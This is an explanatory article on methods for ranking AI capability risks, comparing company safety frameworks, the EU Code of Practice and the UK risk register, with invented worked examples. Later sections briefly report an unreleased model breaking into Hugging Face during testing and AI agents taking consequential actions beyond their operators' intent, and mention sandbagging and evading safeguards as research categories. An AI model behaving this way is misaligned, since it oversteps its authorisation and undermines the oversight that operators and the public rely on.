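# Ranking AI capability risks by likelihood, severity, importance, tractability and neglectedness

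## What is being ranked, and three ways of ranking it

Ranking AI risks means deciding which potential harms from advanced AI systems should get attention first. These systems are general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then do a wide variety of tasks. Some of their skills could also help a person break into a power company's network or make a pathogen, and some researchers worry that the systems could escape human control. Nobody has the money or staff to work on all these risks at once, so governments, AI companies, funders and researchers rank them.

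There are three main ways to rank AI capability risks. A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of severity on the other, and each cell has a priority rating. An estimate of expected harm multiplies the probability of each outcome by the size of its harm and adds up the results. The third method scores a problem by its importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) to estimate how much good an extra unit of money or work would do.

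### From a capability to a risk

An AI model's skill at finding mistakes in source code is a capability, meaning something the system can do whether or not anyone uses it to cause harm. A software company can use it to repair its own products. A criminal group could use it to find an unreported flaw in a program that many hospitals use for patient records, build an attack on that flaw, lock the records of a dozen hospitals and demand a ransom. The hospitals would turn ambulances away and postpone operations, and some patients would die as a result. This scenario is a hazard because it has an actor, a route and an outcome. It becomes a risk once someone estimates its probability and the size of the harm.

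Any step in that chain can fail. The developer may have limited who can use the model, the maker of the hospital program may have found the flaw first (perhaps with the same model), and the hospitals may have good backups. The group could also have bought an equally good attack from other criminals. In that case the uplift, meaning the increase in an actor's chance of success, speed or scale that comes from using the AI system, is close to zero. Two models with the same skills can therefore carry very different risks.

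Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, make the same point with the ocean, a hazard that is a great risk to cross in a rowboat and a small one in the liner Queen Elizabeth. They write risk as hazard divided by safeguards. The formula should not be used for calculation, but it shows that adding safeguards shrinks a risk without ever eliminating it. They also count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner runs less risk from it.

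AI companies often skip the second half of the chain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compared the companies' practice with older safety standards and found that developers mostly decide how much risk to accept by setting capability thresholds, levels of measured capability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Older industries set limits on the harm itself. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and the British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. A capability threshold leaves out who might attack and how well defended the targets are. It still has some merit, since a developer can test what its model does far more easily than it can estimate how many people would like to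 misuse it. But Ziosi and colleagues are right that a test result cannot express risk by itself, because it is evidence about only one link of the chain.

### The four hazards

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary set of measures that model developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* include the code's safety chapter. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow that chapter must always assess four hazards.

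Biological weapons uplift is the possibility that a model helps someone design, make or release a pathogen. The Code groups it with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model could help a novice copy an existing weapon or help an expert make a new one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also makes this distinction.

Cyber offence means attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure. A model can contribute by finding flaws, writing code that exploits them, or letting a small group run many attacks at once.

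Persuasion, which the Code calls harmful manipulation, is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do. The targets may be whole populations or a few powerful decision-makers. The Code emphasizes the risk from long conversations in which people cannot tell that the system is influencing them.

Autonomy or loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The AI system may itself be the actor, for instance by resisting changes to its goals or copying itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies this hazard as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and the other three as malicious use.

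The evidence for the four is uneven. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence on criminal misuse as strong, with many incidents of cyberattack and fraud and their number growing rapidly. For biology it cites a warning from an international group of experts that models' growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for misuse. That warning is a judgement about what could happen rather than a count of attacks. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may record the events that drew the most public attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. Incident counts can also mislead because a hazard with no incidents can still be the worst of the four.

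### What can happen, how likely it is, and how bad

Risk analysts have had trouble agreeing on what "risk" means. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) recalls that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define the word. After four years, the committee recommended that each author define it for himself. Under the definition Kaplan had published with Garrick, which has lasted, asking about a risk means asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does.

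Each answer is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of them:

*R* = {(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂), … , (*s*ₙ, *p*ₙ, *x*ₙ)}

In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as the same list without the probabilities, which is close to what the word means in the hospital story.

The second entry in the triplet is the likelihood, the probability that a defined scenario occurs at least once within a stated period. "A 5% chance of a major attack" has no clear meaning until someone specifies what counts as major and whether the 5% covers a year or a decade. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a degree of confidence given the evidence. Under these definitions, probabilities are needed precisely when data are scarce, as they are for most AI hazards. This answers in principle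 the objection, sometimes raised by critics, that probabilities are out of place without a long record. But it doesn't make anyone's degree of confidence well founded, and two assessors with different evidence will give different numbers.

The third entry is severity, the size of the harm if the scenario occurs, measured in deaths, in money, or on a scale that combines several kinds of harm. Kaplan's example of a fire has a probability of 0.01% and results in $100,000 of damage, two injuries, some environmental problems and a loss of reputation. Expressing severity as one number requires deciding what an injury is worth in dollars.

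Expected harm squeezes the set of triplets into one figure:

expected harm = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ₙ

The unit is usually harm per year, or euros per year when engineers express damage in money (TU Delft, *Definition of Risk*). Suppose an assessor splits the hospital hazard into three scenarios, at most one of which happens in a given year. All the numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Loss | Chance × loss | Chance of a loss this large or larger |
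|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 20% | $5m | $1m | 22.1% |
| A region's hospitals | 2% | $200m | $4m | 2.1% |
| A whole country's hospitals | 0.1% | $10bn | $10m | 0.1% |

The expected harm is $15m a year, and two thirds of it comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The last column gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve, which is calculated by listing the scenarios in order of damage and adding up the probabilities from the bottom.

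They define risk as the whole curve, and the $15m is only its mean. They consider "probability times consequence" a misleading definition because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance whenever the products match. A hazard that costs exactly $15m every year has the same expected harm as the hospital hazard, but a health minister would prepare for the two differently. Their objection is fair when someone reports only the mean. It is weaker when the mean is used to compare many hazards quickly, provided readers can still see the list of scenarios behind the figure.

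That list is never complete. Critics of a well-known reactor safety study had objected that the scenarios to fear were the ones its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding one more line for "other" and giving it a probability like the rest, based on the evidence that nothing of the kind has happened so far. There is much less of this evidence for a model released last month than for nuclear plants, which had been operating for years, so the probability of "other" should be correspondingly higher.

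### How large a risk is, and where the next dollar goes

Showing that a risk is the largest takes different evidence from showing that the next million should be spent on it. Thousands of people may already be working on a very large risk, so that one more changes little, or nobody may know how to reduce it. A smaller risk may have a cheap fix that nobody has funded.

Kaplan and Garrick concluded that a risk can be judged acceptable or unacceptable only together with the costs and benefits of the available options. If design B of a plant is safer than design A but costs more, whether B is worth it depends on what else the money could do. They suggest that spending it on car safety or drinking water might reduce risk much more.

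The matrix and the estimate of expected harm both measure the size of a risk, the matrix roughly, with bands and adjectives, and expected harm with numbers. ITN scoring estimates how much good an additional dollar would do, which a grants committee needs to know and a matrix does not show. Importance is the total harm that would be averted if the problem were fully solved, so an estimate of expected harm can be used directly to calculate it. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each one per cent increase in the resources spent on it. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives, and the fewer it receives, the larger the proportional increase from one more dollar.

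### Who ranks, and for what decision

Governments rank risks to decide how to prepare for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for American policymakers by Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim, divides risk into threat (who would act, and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence, a division familiar from national security work. The first two bear on likelihood and the third on severity. Spending on access controls for powerful models reduces the threat, spending on cyber defence reduces vulnerability, and spending on crisis response limits the consequences. The briefing also notes that officials will read the same cyber scenario differently depending on their view of AI, so a scoring method may not settle their disagreements. Those who think AI is mostly hype will see the scenario as overrated,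 those who think it a powerful but normal technology will see it as manageable, and those who expect superintelligence will see it as a reason for revolutionary regulation.

A developer has to decide whether each hazard is acceptable in the model it is about to release, and has less need to know whether cyber offence is worse than biological weapons uplift. Under the commitments in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a developer identifies the hazards, writes scenarios for each, analyses them, compares the result with acceptance criteria it has specified, and decides whether to go ahead and with what safeguards. Ranking matters when several safeguards need the same engineers.

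Funders, such as charitable foundations and public research agencies, have a fixed budget and more proposals than they can pay for. They directly face the question of where the next dollar should go, and most also have to consider what other funders will pay for anyway.

Researchers rank risks to find out what experts believe and where evidence is missing. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,612 descriptions of AI risks from 65 published classifications and sorted them into 24 subdomains. No classification covered all 24, and the average one covered eight. The subdomain for dangerous capabilities, which includes weapons development, cyber offence, persuasion and self-proliferation, appeared in only a quarter of the documents. This share reflects how often people write about a risk and doesn't measure the risk's size, though it may be a first hint of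 neglect.

### A running example

The three hazards below are invented and stand for no real ones. The numbers are simple enough to check by hand.

| | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Current spending per year | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 30% | $12bn | $2bn | 0.1 |
| Hazard B | 0.8% | $1.2tn | $0.2bn | 0.02 |
| Hazard C | 6% | $15bn | $0.02bn | 0.05 |

A tractability of 0.1 means that one per cent more spending on Hazard A solves 0.1 per cent of the problem. The risk matrix, the estimate of expected harm and the ITN score all start from this table, but each will rank the three hazards in a different order.

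## Choosing the hazards and defining what is scored

The table of Hazards A, B and C depends on earlier decisions to count three hazards, estimate their chances over one year, and represent each loss with a single figure. With real hazards, such decisions can change the ranking as much as the scores do.

### Writing the scenario

A longer period raises every likelihood, but by different proportions. If a hazard has the same chance *p* every year and the years are independent, the chance that it occurs at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Extending the period from one year to five raises the likelihood of Hazard A from 30% to 83%, Hazard B from 0.8% to 3.9% and Hazard C from 6% to 27%. Hazard A is five times as likely as Hazard C over one year but only about three times as likely over five, because a probability can't exceed 100%. A constant yearly chance is a poor assumption for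 AI because new models keep arriving, so a short period is usually the safer choice.

The scenario also needs to specify an actor, because "an AI-assisted biological attack" covers at least two different events. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which of its models need stronger safeguards, sets two thresholds for biology. "High" concerns a novice with basic technical training who makes a known biological threat. "Critical" concerns an expert who develops a dangerous new agent, or a model that completes the whole engineering cycle without human help. There are many more novices than experts, but the expert's weapon could be far worse. An assessor who merges the two may combine the novice's likelihood with the expert's severity, producing a score that fits neither. Even with the actor fixed, the same attack can vary widely in severity, which is why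 the British government's risk register scores a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each hazard.

An assessor can score a risk with or without safeguards. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind first assesses inherent risk, which is the risk without mitigations, and then residual risk, which remains once they are in place. Suppose a cyberattack has an inherent chance of 10% and filters stop four attempts in five, while a manipulation campaign has an inherent chance of 4% and filters stop one in ten. The cyberattack ranks higher before safeguards but lower after them, at 2% against 3.6%. Both rankings are correct, but a manager who acts on the second by moving engineers from cyber filters to manipulation would weaken the filters that made the cyberattack rank lower.

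How well safeguards work depends on how a model is released. Filters on a company's servers do nothing once outsiders can download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies expected harm by a factor for the release condition, which is 1 for public access through the company's servers. Under OpenAI's policy, releasing a model's weights or letting customers retrain it can also make OpenAI's earlier assessment of the model out of date.

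### The baseline without AI

Anterola and colleagues define the harm that AI adds as a difference, summed over the routes by which an attack can happen:

marginal risk = Σ (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

"Without AI" can mean several things. OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. But when Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining misuse risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do. It reasons that a release adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already available.

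Suppose a criminal group has a 1% chance per year of carrying out a $10bn attack with 2021 tools, a 4% chance with the models other companies already sell, and a 5% chance once a new model is out. The new model raises expected harm by $400m a year against the 2021 baseline, but by only $100m against today's models. If five companies release models in turn and each adds one percentage point to the original 1%, the chance rises to 6%, although no company's assessment shows an increase of more than one point.

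OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and not meaningfully increase overall risk. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said the clause was a sign of a coming race to the bottom (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about several companies, since measuring risk relative to competitors could let everyone's standards slip together.

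The choice of baseline should depend on the decision. A company that wants to know what withholding one model would achieve should compare it with the models already available, because withholding it would prevent only the harm it adds beyond theirs. A government or funder ranking hazards wants to know how much harm AI adds in total, and a comparison with existing models would leave out most of it.

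### How finely to divide

Suppose an AI-assisted attack on a national power grid has an 8% chance of happening in a year, and a risk matrix has a boundary between likelihood bands at 5%. If the attack is split into four equally likely hazards by method (deceiving staff, exploiting an unreported software flaw, stealing a supplier's passwords and recruiting an insider), each has a chance of about 2%. The figure is 2% if at most one can happen in a year, and 2.06% if they are independent, since 1 − (1 − 0.0206)⁴ is 8%. All four fall into the lower band, below Hazard C at 6%, even though the total risk to the grid has not changed.

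Splitting a hazard into four variants distorts expected harm less than it distorts a matrix rating. If every variant causes the same loss and at most one can happen in a year, the four expected harms add up to the original figure. But each variant's figure is only a quarter of the original, so the hazard ranks lower unless someone adds the four together. A matrix provides no way to add its cells. Merging hazards distorts the ranking in the opposite direction. Overlapping categories, which surveys sometimes ask experts to score, count the same scenario twice.

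There is no correct number of hazards. It is sensible to split a hazard when its variants need different safeguards or differ greatly in severity, to split all hazards about equally finely, and to report subtotals. These rules matter most when the people drawing up the list have a stake in the result.

Companies change how they group these risks. In April 2025 OpenAI split its "model autonomy" category, separating AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, from long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, because it considered self-improvement a distinct risk and tested for it differently. In April 2026 Google DeepMind combined model misalignment and the use of models in machine learning research into one category, according to the outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

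### OpenAI's five criteria

Inclusion rules decide which hazards get a score at all. In the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
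- **Severe:** a plausible scenario ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could achieve the outcome, at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, with the tools of around 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it from following.

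For tracked categories, OpenAI tests every covered release and adds safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Some capabilities that don't meet the criteria become research categories, for which OpenAI works on better scenarios and tests. OpenAI has not published a hazard-by-hazard scorecard, so every column below except the last is an interpretation.

| | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | OpenAI's decision |
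|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons uplift | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, for novices | Yes | Tracked |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Largely | Only the largest attacks | In scale and cost | Yes, for a single attack | Tracked |
| Persuasion | Disputed | Partly | Hard to show | In scale and cost | Rarely | Dropped |
| Loss of control | Disputed | Only in part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Self-improvement tracked, other parts under research |

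Biological weapons uplift fits the criteria best. OpenAI's tests check whether the model gives useful help at each of five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. The tests measure the quality of the help, but a novice with good advice can still fail in the lab. The hazard is net new only for some actors, since a state with a weapons programme could already have made a pathogen in 2021.

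Cyber offence meets the severity test less easily than its place on the list suggests. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500bn a year for the damage cybercrime does worldwide, with a range from $100bn to $1tn, so the test's "hundreds of billions" is comparable to a full year of cybercrime. A successful attack on many power grids could do that much damage at once. But OpenAI's High threshold is mostly about removing limits on the volume of ordinary attacks, and an increase in those does its damage gradually. The increase counts as net new because the definition includes scale and cost. AI propaganda would count for the same reason, since it does at low cost what governments in 2021 needed offices full of staff to do.

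For loss of control, OpenAI tracks only self-improvement. Its reason is that self-improvement could accelerate AI capabilities so rapidly that they would be hard to follow, a risk it considers plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. The severe harm would come later, if people could no longer oversee the resulting systems. OpenAI made autonomous replication, evading safeguards and deliberate underperformance in tests research categories, and said the scenarios for replication and long-range autonomy weren't yet mature enough to track.

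### Why persuasion left the list

Persuasion had been one of OpenAI's tracked risks since the first version of the framework. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 without making it a research category. By then its models had reached "medium" on persuasion, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It also says persuasion does not fit the criteria but doesn't name the one it fails, and the closest it comes to an explanation is a reference to the definition of severe harm in the same sentence.

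Persuasion plausibly fails the severity test. A chatbot that changes votes can do great damage, but thousands of deaths would also depend on the actions of governments, armies and courts, and nobody could say how many of the deaths to attribute to the chatbot. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, to people who understand AI poorly and to people living under authoritarian rule. Her objection is to the severity threshold itself, because a hazard can ruin many individual lives without meeting OpenAI's definition.

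Other critics suspected that OpenAI had removed persuasion for its own convenience. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies lowered the priority of risks just as their systems were approaching them. The timing gives this suspicion some force, since OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk. But the same revision allowed OpenAI to release models rated High if they had adequate safeguards, so it didn't need to remove persuasion to keep releasing models.

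An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked Goldman and Kahn not to name him, defended the change. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service, because it is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of a chemical or cyber attack. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that society has to respond to much of the problem, but insists that OpenAI should have kept persuasion at least as a research category. That seems right. Tractability should help decide where to address a hazard, but OpenAI used it to decide whether to track the hazard at all. Monitoring after release may well be the best tool, but OpenAI could still keep estimating the size of the risk.

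### What a measurable test does

Requiring hazards to be measurable makes sense for OpenAI's thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model does well enough on a test. But if the same requirement is used to rank hazards, the ones people understand least come last, however large they are.

Nuclear weapons show the effect. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked to the research categories because the expertise is classified and nobody can fully study the subject outside classified settings. It also judged nuclear risks likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, and said it would therefore research nuclear risks first. Physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, are a reason to assign a low likelihood and would justify a low rank, but secrecy is a reason only for uncertainty.

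In the running example, the rules can remove every hazard. On money alone, only Hazard B, at $1.2tn, meets the severity threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. Hazards A and C cost $12bn and $15bn, so neither would be scored, even though Hazard A has a 30% chance of happening every year. If nobody has built a test for Hazard B, there are no hazards left to score.

OpenAI's research categories soften this, since the company keeps working on what it can't yet measure, but a hazard can still appear before that work is finished. By August 2026 one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. That is close to OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without a human directing it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes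 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Fully tracking long-range autonomy might not have prevented the breach, since cyber offence was already a tracked category. But the breach does show that the lack of a test for a hazard is poor evidence that the hazard is far off.

### The lists side by side

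| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | EU Code of Practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons uplift | Tracked | Three tiers | Critical and tracked levels | Always assessed |
| Cyber offence | Tracked | Three tiers | Critical level | Always assessed |
| Persuasion | Absent | Listed, no tiers | Critical level | Always assessed |
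| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked, other parts under research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Critical levels for AI research, tracked level for stealth | Always assessed |

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company was building on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. The threshold covers only models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in identified high-stakes contexts, where this could reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale. This narrow definition is the best answer to the claim that persuasion is too vague to track, but it leaves out slower influence on ordinary users.

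In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced tracked capability levels, which are meant to catch less extreme risks earlier. It set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk and for machine learning research and misalignment, but not for cyber offence or manipulation. The outside review of this version welcomes the new levels but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement. The thresholds are open to that criticism because whoever applies them must judge what counts as "severe scale". Anterola and colleagues also point out that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on added harm and OpenAI's on what a model can do, so a model can cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

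Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has changed the form of its policy as well as the contents. Early versions set capability levels and the safeguards each required, with a commitment to pause if the company couldn't provide them in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February, centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Anterola and colleagues found no cyber threshold in it. The preceding version had said that cyber capabilities could pose serious risks but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, and Anthropic dropped the category without settling either point. (Anthropic had revised the policy to version 3.4 by July.)

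Cyber offence is a strange gap, since the evidence of actual misuse is strongest there. It is also where OpenAI first judged a model to have reached its Critical threshold, in September 2026 (*Path to Astra*). One can defend the omission because a threshold that nobody can define commits a company to nothing, and the skill of finding software flaws also helps defenders. But Anterola and colleagues object that the company keeps testing for cyber capabilities without committing in its policy to apply safeguards if the results are bad.

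The EU Code of Practice sets the same four hazards for every developer that follows it, so no company can drop a hazard when its models become more capable in that area. As of April 2025, the draft made testing for disinformation risks voluntary, and some Members of the European Parliament protested. The final version included harmful manipulation among the four hazards.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet this code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework covers all four hazards, including persuasion, which the company had removed a year earlier. But OpenAI estimates severity and probability only for the other three. It sets no tiers for persuasion, which it still prefers to handle by monitoring after release. The framework's threshold for serious harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1bn of damage from a single incident, so all three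 hazards in the running example would now qualify.

Having two documents lets a company meet the legal minimum in one and concentrate on the worst outcomes in its own framework. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The drawback is that the company then defines "severe" in two ways, so one document can cover a hazard that the other leaves out. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and in September it was still using the existing one to rate its newest model.

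Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and kept to predefined categories such as weapons and cyber offence. Redrawing the categories won't fix this weakness. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more than it promises. Kaplan and Garrick's extra line for "other" would be easy to add to any of these lists, and would require assessors to put a number on hazards that nobody has named.

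## Scoring hazards on a risk matrix

To fill in a risk matrix, an assessor divides likelihood and severity into bands, places each hazard in the cell where its two bands meet, and reads off the rating in that cell. The rating may be a word or a colour. Often the assessor numbers the bands from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers, so a hazard in the top band for both likelihood and severity scores 25.

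### The UK National Risk Register

The British government puts nearly a hundred dangers to the country on one matrix. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. Each risk belongs to a government department, which scores it, and panels of experts then challenge the score. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) uses these bands, with deaths and money as two examples of impact:

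| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The likelihood is the chance that a "reasonable worst-case scenario" happens at least once within a set period. This scenario is the worst plausible version of a risk, which officials choose after discarding highly unlikely variations. For a pandemic, they assume up to half the population falls ill. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives that scenario a likelihood of 5 to 25% and a catastrophic impact.

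The period is two years for malicious risks and five years for accidents and natural hazards, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. Risks with the same likelihood score can therefore have different annual probabilities. For example, a cyberattack with a 10% chance over two years and a flood with a 10% chance over five years both score 4, but the chance in any one year is about 5.1% for the cyberattack and about 2.1% for the flood.

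For malicious risks, officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of the targets, and express the result as a percentage. AI can therefore raise a score on the register by making attackers more capable, even if it has no entry of its own.

Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials score each from 0 to 5 and combine the results into one number. In the table, one death at the bottom of band 1 gets the same score as £1m of damage. At the bottom of band 5, about a thousand deaths get the same score as £10bn, or £10m per death. The implied value of a life rises tenfold between these bands because the cost bands grow by a factor of ten and the death bands by a factor of five. Any matrix that compares different kinds of harm contains exchange rates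 like these, even if nobody meant to set them.

The scores can also change a lot between editions. The 2025 matrix rated the impact of losing drinking water as minor, but the 2026 edition rates it as catastrophic. On the cost scale, that is a jump from millions of pounds to tens of billions. The UK government attributes the change to further analysis showing much larger effects on essential services, so the new score mostly reflects a change in officials' understanding of the risk.

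Checking the likelihoods is harder. The 2025 register raised disruption to global oil trade routes from a 2 to a 3, which means a chance of 1 to 5%. By July 2026 the Strait of Hormuz had closed, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). That doesn't show the score was wrong, because a few unlikely risks should occur among the register's 89 entries. A fair test would count how many risks with each likelihood score occurred within their periods.

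### How the register treats AI

AI does not appear on the matrix because the UK government reserves the matrix for acute risks, which are separate events that need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a continuous challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. It says it handles chronic risks separately because their "systemic and enduring nature" makes the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective. Chronic risks last appeared in the register in 2020. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* (July 2025) covers 26 of them, including the use and capability of AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

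The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July and kept this arrangement. Defence Online counted seven new risks, including cyberattacks on water infrastructure, data infrastructure and police systems; interference in the democratic process; and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. The government removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies from the register. The guide to this edition describes AI as making other risks worse, by automating cyberattacks and lowering the skill they need. At each update, departments must also show how chronic risks such as AI interact with the acute ones.

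Adding AI's contribution to an existing entry in the register works reasonably well for cyber offence, because the register already includes cyberattacks. It works less well for loss of control, which may have no existing entry.

In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered as a Cabinet Office minister and did not commit to including them. He pointed to AI's place among the chronic risks and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. Asked in another question how adequate the department judged current risk modelling for frontier AI to be, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the work of the government's AI Security Institute but did not assess the modelling.

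The subject had become more pressing by September, when Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about several incidents over the summer. In these, AI agents left to work on a task for hours or days took consequential actions beyond what their operators had intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported such cases.

The Cabinet Office announced in October 2026 that the government would consider loss of control in its new cyber security legislation (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*). It also described work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and warned that a major incident could develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Prime Minister Andy Burnham later told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems (ITPro, *AI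 could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

An emergency that develops unusually fast is an acute risk by the register's definition. The chronic label suits AI's effects on jobs or public trust, which have no start date, but a runaway agent disabling a payments network would be an event like any other on the matrix. Not knowing the probability is a poor reason for leaving it off, since the register already scores a pandemic caused by an unidentified pathogen. A better reason is that any score would go out of date quickly. Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks the best models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and at that rate it would grow about 28-fold in two years. Even so, an entry with a wide range would give planners a scenario to prepare for. The government uses the classified assessment behind the register to plan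 for the most severe risks, and without an entry, officials would have to remember the hazard some other way.

### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

The chip company NVIDIA, which also releases AI models, uses a scored version of the same idea in its frontier AI risk policy, with scores from 1 to 64. A scale like this comes from multiplying small whole-number ratings, for example three ratings from 1 to 4. A third rating lets an assessor account for something besides likelihood and severity, such as how hard a harm would be to detect or control. This matters for AI because a model's misbehaviour can go unnoticed for weeks.

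A 64-point scale is much less precise than it sounds, because three ratings from 1 to 4 can produce only 16 different products. Very different hazards can get the same score. Ratings of 4, 4 and 1 give 16, and so do ratings of 2, 2 and 4. A company that sets a limit at some score will treat these two hazards alike, although the first has the top rating on two factors and the second on only one. Adding a third factor also gives the assessor one more number to choose.

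### Scoring Hazards A, B and C

The running example uses the register's likelihood bands, applied to one year. Its loss bands break at $1bn, $10bn, $100bn and $1tn, so band 1 covers losses under $1bn and band 5 covers losses over $1tn.

| | Chance in a year | Likelihood band | Loss | Severity band | Matrix score | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 30% | 5 | $12bn | 3 | 15 | $3.6bn |
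| Hazard C | 6% | 4 | $15bn | 3 | 12 | $0.9bn |
| Hazard B | 0.8% | 2 | $1.2tn | 5 | 10 | $9.6bn |

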